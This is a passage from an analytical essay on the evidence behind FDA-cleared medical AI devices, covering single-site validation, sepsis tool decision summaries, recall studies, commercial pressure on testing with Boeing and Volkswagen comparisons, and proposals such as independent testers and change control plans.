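The figure of 126 is less worrying for robustness than it looks, because old records from a new hospital can expose a serious flaw, as they did for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. The figure of 93 is more relevant, but it measures what companies published, so some of those 89 devices may have passed tests at ten hospitals.

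Reporting seems to have improved little since then. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Companies reported site locations for 18% of them, sample sizes for 47% (the median was again 300) and participants' demographics for 4.5%.

According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, the makers of 22.8% of orthopaedic AI devices reported that they had done no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier product. 510(k) clearance allows this, and it may be reasonable for a small change to a familiar device.

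### A chest X-ray model at three hospitals

To find out whether single-site testing matters, Wu and colleagues trained three models to detect a collapsed lung. All three used the same leading neural-network design, but each was trained on X-rays from a different place: the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, Stanford in California, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers then tested each model on patients from all three sites.

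The models did substantially worse on patients from sites other than the one where they were trained. The one trained at the National Institutes of Health, for example, performed well on new patients there but much worse on patients from Stanford and Boston.

The gap between white and Black patients widened too. Among the Boston patients, the model trained in Boston had AUCs that differed by 0.024 between the two groups. For the two models from elsewhere, the difference was 0.043 and 0.109, or 1.8 and 4.5 times as large. A gap of 0.109 means about 11 more correct rankings per 100 pairs of patients in one group than in the other. (In the main text, Wu and colleagues write that accuracy itself fell by these factors, which is a slip. A footnote has the correct version.)

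The researchers attribute the variation to differences in patient demographics. Those may be part of the cause, but the hospitals also differed in equipment, disease frequency and probably labelling, and the experiment changed all of these at once. The results show that a company could test a model thoroughly at one hospital and have no warning of either problem. They don't show that any approved product fails in this way, because the models were the researchers' own.

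### The search for patient outcomes

The most striking recent count comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They listed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and searched for clinical evidence in three steps:

1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device and maker together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
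2. They extracted trial registration numbers from the devices' FDA summary pages. A registered trial is one whose plan is in a public register, here ClinicalTrials.gov.
3. They searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
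| Patient outcomes assessed | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as measuring a patient outcome only if its main measure was something like death, stroke, readmission or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, 25 enrolled 500 patients or fewer, and only nine reported any results by subgroup. The figure of 34 is itself slightly high, because a table in the paper classes four of the trials as retrospective.

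The search could easily have missed trials, because a trial counted only if the FDA's page for the device gave its registration number. A company that started a trial after clearance could not have cited it in a summary written beforehand. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and could not see companies' internal tests. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage may not be specific to AI.

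The paper's title therefore claims too much. The search found three devices with this kind of evidence, but it didn't show that nobody tested the other 1,354. Still, the broad conclusion would hold even if the search had missed nine in ten of the devices with such evidence, because the true number would then be 30, or about 2%. A hospital that wants public proof of benefit before buying a device will almost never find it.

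How much that matters depends on the product. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and only three of the trials, but many radiology tools do modest tasks, such as measuring an organ, for which few people would demand a mortality trial. It is reasonable to require one for a sepsis alert, but the trial would have to be large. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. A trial of 2,000 patients, split into two equal groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to about 6.5%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% with the same probability would take about 27,000 patients.

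They propose that devices be validated before clearance on old but diverse data, with compulsory reporting of demographics. This is closer to a robustness test and would also be much cheaper. They illustrate the danger of weak evidence with Epic's first sepsis model. That model had no known clearance, so stricter rules for cleared devices would not have covered it.

### One sepsis tool's decision summary

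Counts cannot measure how good a test was. In April 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, through the De Novo route. Innolitics reproduces the agency's decision summary, which is nearly 50 pages long.

The tool does a narrower job than the invented alert and does not monitor the ward. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture also orders the score, much like a laboratory test. The software reads up to 22 inputs and rates the patient's risk once, as low, medium, high or very high.

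Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients from three hospitals in Illinois and Missouri, then tested it on patients from three other hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan. The main analysis covered 698 patients, 151 of whom had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUC was 0.81, above the goal of 0.75 set in advance.

The FDA describes the three test hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but a table in the same summary shows that two of them, in Chicago and Royal Oak, had supplied 180 of the 366 patients on whom Prenosis checked the model before locking it. The final test appears to have used different patients, but because both hospitals had played a part in development, only the Boston hospital, with 356 patients, provided strictly external validation.

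| Change | What Prenosis did | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital | Tested 698 patients at three hospitals, one of them wholly new | AUC 0.81 overall, no figures by hospital |
| Measurement error | Simulated each patient's inputs 1,000 times with errors, such as up to 15.6 mmHg in systolic blood pressure | Median AUC still 0.81 |
| Missing results | Deleted all ten optional inputs for 305 patients with complete records | 76 patients moved to a lower risk category and 7 to a higher one |
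| Fresh blood instead of the frozen samples used in the study | Substituted fresh results for up to 106 patients | Three patients changed category |
| Other doctors judging who had sepsis | Had doctors from other hospitals reassess 70 patients | 97% agreement |
| Age, sex, race and weakened immunity | Gave the FDA separate results | None |
| Under-18s, intensive care and labour wards | No validation | The FDA lists these as limitations |
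| A different frequency of sepsis, or different habits in ordering blood cultures | No test described | None |

These tests are serious, and several match the defeaters that a reviewer of the invented alert would raise. If any of the 12 required inputs is still missing after three and a half hours, the software gives no score. A hospital whose laboratory closes at night would therefore often get no score rather than a falsely reassuring one.

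The software did worse when optional inputs were missing. Of the 305 patients, 90 had sepsis. The software put 76 of them (84%) in the high or very high risk category with complete data, but only 56 (62%) with ten inputs deleted. Most of the errors understated risk, which is the dangerous direction. Deleting all ten is an extreme case, since no patient in the study lacked more than seven, but deleting five still cut the number to 66 (73%).

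The FDA nevertheless concluded that the tool met its acceptance criteria "even in an extreme imputation scenario" (imputation means filling in missing values with estimates). The criteria required the share of patients with sepsis to rise from each category to the next, and the 95% intervals for that share not to overlap between low and high, or between medium and very high. The tool failed the second requirement with ten inputs deleted, because the published intervals for medium and very high overlap, at 24–47% and 26–88%. It also failed with five deleted, though the overlap was slight. These overlaps are weak evidence of a fault, because they are partly due to the small number of patients in the top category.

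The criteria were also a poor match for the hazard, because a tool could miss many cases and still meet them as long as its categories stayed in the right order. A limit on the share of sepsis patients rated low or medium would have immediately revealed the effect of missing inputs.

The thresholds may not have transferred perfectly either. Prenosis set the boundary between low and medium so that half of the training patients without sepsis would fall above it. In the final test, 322 of 547 patients without sepsis (59%) fell above it. The increase could be due to the new hospitals, or the model may have fitted its training data too closely.

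Innolitics also reproduces the summary for eCART, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care among ward patients. Its maker, AgileMD, obtained 510(k) clearance in June 2024. The company tested eCART on about 1.77 million past hospital stays and 206,000 later ones, all at the same three health systems. The AUC barely changed, from 0.835 to 0.828. The share of scores before a deterioration that reached the lower alert threshold fell from 51.8% to 48.8%.

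These numbers are much larger than the 698 patients in the ImmunoScore study, but they still come from only three health systems. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because AgileMD treated about 133 million scores as independent even though each stay contributed roughly 75 of them. The summary gives results by race and by illness, which the ImmunoScore summary lacks, but it has no results by hospital and no test with altered or missing inputs. It also states that every racial group met the performance thresholds, but doesn't give their values. AgileMD may have done the missing tests and analyses and shown them to the FDA.

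The FDA's ImmunoScore order turned many of these tests into special controls for later sepsis software of the same type. Developers must test the effect of input errors and missing inputs, and analyse results by study site, relevant demographic group and the system that acquired the data. These controls are the nearest thing in US law to a list of robustness tests for sepsis software. Developers still choose the size of each change and the pass mark.

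None of these tests shows that the tool helps patients. Prenosis tested whether 30 clinicians understood the results screen by asking them to interpret a picture of it. The ImmunoScore study did not assess the tool's effect on clinical decisions or treatment, an acknowledged limitation (Diagnostics World News, 2024).

Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, which the FDA (2026) cleared in April under the same rule, has somewhat more evidence of benefit. Its maker describes it as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Medical Device Network reports a prospective study in which the system caught 82% of cases, and patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded promptly to its alerts. But doctors were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly,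 so the patients who got a fast response may have differed in other ways or been on better-staffed wards.

### What recalls can and cannot reveal

If weak testing lets bad products through, some of them should cause problems after approval. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product already on the market, and for software this is often just an update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%).

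| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are new, so late recalls have had less time to happen, which inflates that share. But first recalls were still most frequent in the first year when Lee and colleagues accounted for how long each device had been on sale. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in year one, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. Better testing before sale would be most likely to catch problems that appear this early.

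Lee and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation in their FDA summaries as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches may be one reason.

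Sales volume may also affect recall rates, and the study did not adjust for it. Suppose two products have the same flaw, and each hospital that uses one has a 1% chance per year of noticing it and prompting a recall. A product in 10 hospitals has about a 10% chance of a recall within a year, while one in 300 hospitals has about a 95% chance. Large public companies probably sell to more hospitals. They may also have more staff to log complaints and file recalls, while a start-up might quietly release a fix. The study excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

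The link between recalls and missing validation has similar problems. An established manufacturer can add an AI feature to a scanner it already sells widely, get the feature cleared without a new clinical study, and later recall the scanner for a hardware fault. The comparison would count that as a recall of an unvalidated AI device. It also counts a device as unvalidated if the public summary reported no validation, even though some may have been done.

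A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. An earlier paper with the same totals, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43. After adjusting for other device characteristics and time on the market, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. They conclude that there is an association, but the data are also compatible with no association.

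Neither study shows how many recalls a robustness test could have prevented. Testing a model's performance on new patients would not reveal a physical hazard, and a diagnostic error may come from a programming mistake that occurs in every hospital. Ren and colleagues report that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often, and a test of the software alone would miss those too. To estimate the number of preventable recalls, someone would have to read each recall notice and identify which failures appeared only with certain patients, equipment or routines.

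Recalls also miss the failures that robustness tests are best at finding. If a sepsis alert misses more patients at a rural hospital than at a city one, nurses there see some patients deteriorate without an alert but get no error message. Every sepsis alert misses some patients, so nobody files a complaint. Researchers at Michigan had to compare the scores from Epic's first model with patients' outcomes to find the cases it had missed.

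## Commercial pressure and the strength of pre-approval tests

A company that runs one more robustness test pays for the test and for the delay. If it skips the test and the product has a flaw, patients bear much of the harm. The company can therefore lose money on a test that would benefit society, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

### A one-month test

Suppose the sepsis company could spend another month testing its alert on records from rural hospitals. The figures here are invented. The test has a 10% chance of catching a serious flaw, which the company would repair before launch. The delay would cost the company 2 million dollars. Shipping the flaw would cost the company 10 million in compensation, repairs and lost customers, and would cost society 50 million in total, including the company's 10 million.

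On average, the test saves the company 1 million (10% of 10 million) and costs it 2 million, so the company skips it. The same test saves society 5 million (10% of 50 million) for the same 2 million.

More generally, let p be the chance of catching a flaw, D the cost of the delay to the company, L the company's loss from shipping the flaw, and S society's loss. The test pays for the company if

pL > D

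and for society if

pS > D + B

where B is the benefit that patients lose by waiting for the product. If B is zero, society should want the test whenever p is above 4%, but the company will run it only if p is above 20%. Many robustness tests probably fall between the two, because each one looks for a specific flaw that the product may well not have.

B is rarely zero, though. If the alert works, some patients it would have saved will die during the extra month. Society's net gain from the test is 3 million minus B, so the test is no longer worthwhile once B exceeds 3 million. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. At 10 million a death, B passes that threshold if the alert would prevent more than about one death every three months across all its hospitals.

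A company that says delay causes deaths therefore needs evidence that its product saves lives. Abulibdeh and colleagues found such public evidence for hardly any AI devices. The 50 million figure is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how much harm an undiscovered flaw would do.

Competition can widen the gap between the company's interests and society's. If a rival signs up hospitals during the extra month, it gains the sales the company loses, and patients may get a similar product anyway. Part of the 2 million is then a transfer between companies rather than a loss to society. L may also be much smaller than 10 million if nobody traces the harm to the software.

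### Ways to get an easier pass

Besides running a good test or none, a company can run a weak one or change what the test has to prove. The middle column of the table lists facts about medical AI from the public record. The last column lists what else would have to be true for commercial pressure to be weakening the tests.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test sites | Wu and colleagues found no report of testing at more than one site for 93 of 130 devices | Companies choose hospitals where they expect good results |
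| A narrow or vague intended use | Companies offer reduced versions of their products in the US, according to one of them | Some narrow the use to avoid a revealing test, or word it broadly enough to cover untested patients |
| Criteria set after the results | The FDA recommends fixing criteria in advance but does not generally require it | Companies move the pass mark |
| Choice of certifier | In the EU, companies choose and pay their notified body, and may try another after a refusal | They choose lenient ones |
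| Reliance on an older device | Most AI devices reach the US market this way | Companies deliberately pick older devices with weak evidence |
| Lobbying over the rules | Companies and trade groups publish petitions and letters | The resulting rules make tests weaker |

Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that 510(k) clearance lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, so relying on an older device can weaken the evidence for a newer one even if nobody intends it.

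In the United States, the FDA lets accredited outside organisations review some 510(k) applications, but there is no clear sign so far that the choice of certifier matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that companies had recalled 5.5% of the devices eligible for outside review and 4.1% of the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, recalls were estimated to be less likely among eligible devices, but the interval was very wide. Companies with eligible devices can still choose FDA review, so the comparison does not isolate the devices that an outside organisation actually reviewed.

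Narrowing the intended use is often the right response to a failed test, so the decision is hard to judge from outside. A company might exclude rural hospitals because its alert failed there, or because it did not want to pay to test it there. The published intended use would be the same in both cases.

### A petition to skip review

In October 2025, a consultancy petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology software from new 510(k) applications if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a related type. In return, the manufacturer would monitor the product after launch, train users and disclose more about it.

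The FDA refused the petition in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments opposed it. The agency replied that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer will test its next product properly. As evidence, it said that every 510(k) application it had cleared under one product code over several years had been put on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in test methods or results. Many of these applications came from companies with an earlier clearance.

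Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* uses the same figure to argue that the FDA expects too much. (It says that testing was the problem in "most cases", while Carey reports every case.) The holds show that companies regularly submit tests that reviewers consider inadequate, but they don't show why. Pressure to launch, inexperience and unclear guidance could all produce the same result. The FDA eventually cleared all these devices, so it could help settle the argument by publishing what changed during each hold. If companies repaired their models or withdrew claims, the reviewers were finding real problems, but if companies mostly rewrote documents, that would support Harrison.ai's argument.

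Harrison.ai also complains that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's uses after regulatory feedback, though it concedes that such changes may sometimes be appropriate. Tracking them would help both sides, because it could show which uses products fail in and which ones companies drop because of cost.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition, arguing that skipping review "shifts risk from developers to patients and clinicians" and that a company's clearance for mammography software is little evidence of how well its lung software works. It adds that radiology AI may fail silently, for example by missing a finding. Radiologists have a stake in the matter because AI may take over some of their work, but many also report that products perform worse than expected on their own patients.

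### What industry and officials want

Public submissions are good evidence of what companies want from the rules, but they cannot show how companies run their tests. In its comments on the FDA's generative AI paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It doesn't want a product's position on the FDA's two axes to automatically determine how it reaches the market. It also asks for examples of when running a product in the background, with its output hidden from staff, would provide enough evidence. This would not be an easy test, because a background trial on live patients can reveal problems that benchmarks miss.

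Innolitics, which earns fees from companies preparing submissions, urges companies to comment on whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval. Its reason is openly commercial, since the answer determines whether the burden of evidence "stays parked in front of revenue".

Some industry groups also resist new checks after approval. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* covers comments on a separate FDA request from 2025. The trade associations AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, along with the device maker Olympus, argued that existing quality-management rules are enough for AI. Those rules rely partly on complaints, which are a poor way to detect that a sepsis alert misses more patients in one hospital than in another.

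In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI Act's duties for medical devices to apply only through medical device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that it made this case directly to the President of the European Commission and to member states' representatives. In May 2026, negotiators rejected this position and kept medical devices under the Act. But the start of the duties moved to August 2028, which MedTech Europe (2026) says reflects one of its key recommendations. It is now pursuing its original aim through the revision of medical device law.

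Its argument against duplicate assessments is reasonable, and a single assessment could be just as strict, depending on what the revised device law contains. The AI Act explicitly requires companies to set thresholds before testing, and a revision that dropped this duty would remove a useful protection against moving the pass mark.

Officials also say openly that they want speed. When the FDA announced the generative AI paper, it cited a government priority to "accelerate the delivery of innovative medical products to market", while promising to protect patients. The agency relaxed its decision support guidance in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that then-commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It adds that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual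 for changes of that size. *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that Makary also presented the changes as promoting capital investment in AI.

An agency could speed up review without weakening it by adding reviewers or giving clearer instructions, but the FDA has recently lost specialist staff. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) republishes a Reuters investigation based partly on interviews with five current and former FDA scientists. It reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left during government cuts in early 2025. These scientists, who had no commercial interest in the devices, did robustness testing as part of their work. They tried to "break" the devices' AI models by testing them in a range of clinical situations and checking whether performance deteriorated over time.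 Two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The government says that it applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

### Evidence that pressure weakened a test

It is much harder to show that pressure changed a particular test. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure as one explanation for the higher recall rate at public companies, but they had no data on deadlines. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. These figures are consistent with investors pushing for speed, but they cover only recalled devices, so they cannot show how public companies test their products in general.

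The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, the device company Acclarent announced that TruDi would use machine learning. In a lawsuit described by Reuters, a patient who had a stroke after surgery in 2023 alleges that Acclarent "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market" and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it.

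Acclarent denies the allegations, which Reuters could not verify, and says it only distributed the system. Reports of malfunctions and injuries rose from eight in the roughly three years before the change to at least 100 in the four years after. But these reports are unconfirmed and cannot establish a cause, and the number of operations may also have risen. Internal documents could show when and why the company chose the 80% goal, if it existed, but the relevant court material is under a protective order.

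### Boeing and Volkswagen

Investigators outside medicine have had access to such documents. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Before each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by staff of the Democratic majority, blames faulty technical assumptions, production pressure, Boeing's lack of openness and poor oversight by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. This result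 was a serious defeater in safety-case terms, but Boeing kept its argument.

The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. This gave Boeing a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees. The Senate Commerce Committee describes how this can create a conflict, as when one witness had to conduct engine tests for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass them. It also describes "relentless" schedule pressure on Boeing's production staff in the MAX programme. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The chairman of the House committee replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

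In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that staff had turned to this software after realising they could not design a diesel engine that both met the stricter US limits and would sell well. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring emissions on real roads, much as the Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on their own patients.

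Similar allegations have been made about clinical software, though not about AI. US electronic health record software had to pass a certification test for doctors using it to qualify for government incentive payments. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the vendor eClinicalWorks typed the 16 drug codes needed for the test directly into its software instead of letting it retrieve any code from a complete database. McDermott's *False Claims Act Settlement w/ eClinicalWorks* notes that the 16 drugs were in publicly available test scripts. The company settled in 2017 without a finding of liability. Healthcare Dive reports that another vendor, NextGen, later settled claims that it had used an "auxiliary product" designed only for the certification.

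A slightly less predictable test would have caught the shortcut attributed to eClinicalWorks. If a database contains 5,000 drugs and the software can handle only 16 of them, a tester who picks one drug at random has a 99.7% chance of exposing the problem.

Neither case outside medicine applies fully to medical AI. Unlike the FAA, the FDA does not let a company's employees approve the company's products on the agency's behalf. The Boeing crashes were also impossible to miss, and they led to investigations with access to internal records. A sepsis alert could contribute to as many deaths, spread over hundreds of hospitals, without anyone connecting them.

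Volkswagen deliberately cheated on a test that someone else had designed. A medical AI company usually designs its own test, so it can get a flattering result without breaking any rule, and possibly without realising it. Repeated attempts on the same data can tune a model to its test almost as effectively as deliberate cheating, and punishing fraud would not prevent this.

### The case against more testing before approval

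The best argument against heavier testing is that waiting also harms patients. Harrison.ai says the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that an X-ray taken at night in a rural area may go unread until much later. The company wants to sell software that looks for more than 100 findings at once. According to its petition, AI helps with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or Asia.

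The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so the route to market is not closed, but most of those devices probably do much narrower jobs. A more serious weakness in Harrison.ai's argument is that its article does not measure how many patients the delay harms. Countries that already use these products widely could supply that evidence. If hospitals there find more cancers at a treatable stage after adopting the software, and similar hospitals without it do not, B would be large and regulators should count it.

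Small companies have a stronger complaint about cost. Innolitics warns that evidence required before launch "can bankrupt companies before they get to market". Suppose a start-up has 3 million dollars left and spends half a million a month. A one-month test would use a sixth of its remaining time, and a request for two more hospitals could put it out of business. Patients would then never get the product, and larger companies would face less competition. An average delay cost of 2 million does not reflect this risk.

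Companies also have their own reasons to test. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argue that companies might join voluntary monitoring after approval to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The same incentives apply to tests before approval. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability because a doctor, informed of the risks, chose to use the device. Coleman and Pencina argue that this defence would not protect makers of complex AI whose risks doctors cannot fully assess.

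In the example, a shipped flaw costs the company 10 million dollars, and the test would be worthwhile for the company if liability raised that above 20 million. That would require patients or hospitals to trace injuries to the software, which they may manage for a wrong drug dose but would find much harder for a missing sepsis alert. Liability is also a weaker incentive for small firms, because a company with 4 million dollars and no insurance cannot lose 10 million. The firms that are least able to afford a test may therefore also risk the least money by skipping it.

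Regulators can sometimes reduce the cost of testing without losing much information. Harrison.ai supports accepting tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of studies in which several radiologists read many cases with and without the software. It argues that such studies are expensive and that clinicians routinely check the software's output. The FDA is less confident in this checking as a safeguard. In screening mammography, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. A sensible compromise would be to choose the test based on the main doubt about the product. If regulators doubt that the software works with other scanners, a test on stored images from 30 hospitals would be more informative than a study of 20 radiologists reading images from one hospital. But finding out whether doctors trust the software too much requires a study with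 doctors.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

Independent testing is the most obvious remedy, but testers have a reason to please a company that selects and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories also cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Medical AI is also harder to audit than factory pollution, because there is often no agreed limit to check against.

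A regulator could adapt this by assigning testers to products and collecting the fees itself. The testers should also help choose which changes to test. If the company chooses all the tests, even accurate results from an independent laboratory will cover only what the company wanted measured.

Sealed data would prevent the shortcut alleged against eClinicalWorks, as long as the tester draws new cases for each product and reports every attempt. Someone also has to update the data, because records from 2020 cannot show how an alert handles monitors introduced in 2026. The data should come from enough hospitals, including small ones.

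Publishing results for each hospital would help buyers compare products. In the example, it would raise L, since a company with poor results would lose customers sooner. A company whose alert works well in small hospitals could also benefit, since it now has few ways to prove this. But if publication is compulsory and testing is voluntary, companies have a reason to test less. The regulator would therefore have to specify a minimum set of tests and require companies to publish all the results.

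Neither the FDA nor Europe's notified bodies openly charge fees that depend on approval, which would be an obvious conflict of interest. But a notified body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to another. Assigning notified bodies to companies would remove that risk. The FDA has no competitor for its decisions, though industry helps fund it. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that fees make up $3.9 billion of the agency's $7.2 billion budget request for 2027, across everything it regulates. The FDA also negotiates its device fees with industry, and these agreements include targets for review times. Negotiators could add a measure of quality, such as how often a cleared product later performs much worse at new hospitals than it did in the evidence the FDA accepted.

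Making tests quicker may be easier than changing anyone's motives. A public testing service could keep sealed records from a wide range of hospitals and charge small companies less. If the service cut the sepsis company's delay from a month to a week, the cost of the delay would fall from 2 million dollars to about half a million. The company expects to save 1 million by catching the flaw, so it would run the test even if nobody required it.

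## Earlier approval in exchange for later monitoring

Letting a product onto the market with less evidence and watching it closely once hospitals use it would shorten a company's delay, as would faster tests. The FDA raises this option in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. In a passage quoted by Innolitics, the agency's device centre considers whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks by relying more on monitoring. Covington takes this as a signal that the FDA may be open to moving some safety work from before the sale to after it.

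Exchanging earlier approval for later monitoring predates generative AI. The FDA can make further studies a condition of approving the highest-risk devices, so its 2015 guidance let it leave some questions about them until after approval. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the FDA has no general power to impose such a condition, though it can order surveillance of some devices whose failure could seriously harm patients.

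### What the trade would gain and cost

Some evidence does not exist until people use a product. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that testers can sample a patient-interviewing chatbot's conversations in advance, because no archive contains them. A supervised launch would produce real conversations to sample. It would also show how carefully clinicians check the software's output once they are used to it, which is hard to simulate.

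Patients can also benefit from a mediocre product. If a rural hospital has 40 sepsis cases a year and an alert catches only 65% of them, it still flags 26 patients, some of whom the nurses would otherwise have found later. Keeping the alert off the market until it catches 80% of cases could do more harm than selling it, as long as the nurses keep checking the patients it doesn't flag.

However, the trade also shifts the burden of proof from the company to whoever wants the product withdrawn. The product stays on sale while they make their case, which can take years. Researchers published the poor Michigan results for Epic's first sepsis model in 2021, yet more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Withdrawing a drug can also take years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker confirm the benefit in a further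 trial. The trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said in her experience "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own products. If so, the conflict of interest in testing before approval would continue after approval. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the telemedicine group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable and asks for change control plans.

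### Updates agreed in advance

A change control plan, authorised in advance, lets a developer make listed updates without a new application. These updates can include retraining the model, according to Medical Device Network. In the United States, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

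The company can include its robustness tests in the plan. If the sepsis company wants to retrain its alert every year, the plan could require each new version to meet these conditions on fresh records:

- It catches at least 75% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags at most 15% of other patients at hospitals that supplied no training data.
- It stays within both limits when the company alters blood pressures to imitate older monitors.
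- It stays within both limits when the company deletes night-time blood results.
- It catches at least 65% of cases in every age group.

The company has to rerun all of these tests, because D'Amour and colleagues found that two versions can have different weaknesses even if they differ only in their random seed. An adequate version might still fail by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and the results are independent, it will fail at least one about 19% of the time. So the plan should specify what happens after a failure. The safest choice is usually to keep the old version running while the company investigates.

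Fixed limits also prevent a slow decline across updates. If the plan only required each version to be no more than two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower detection from 80% to 70% without breaking the rule.

Some updates don't change the model but still need testing. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* lists changes to system integration among the updates device software may receive. For example, connecting the alert to a new laboratory system could change the units of every lactate result. The company would catch this only if it tested the whole installation.

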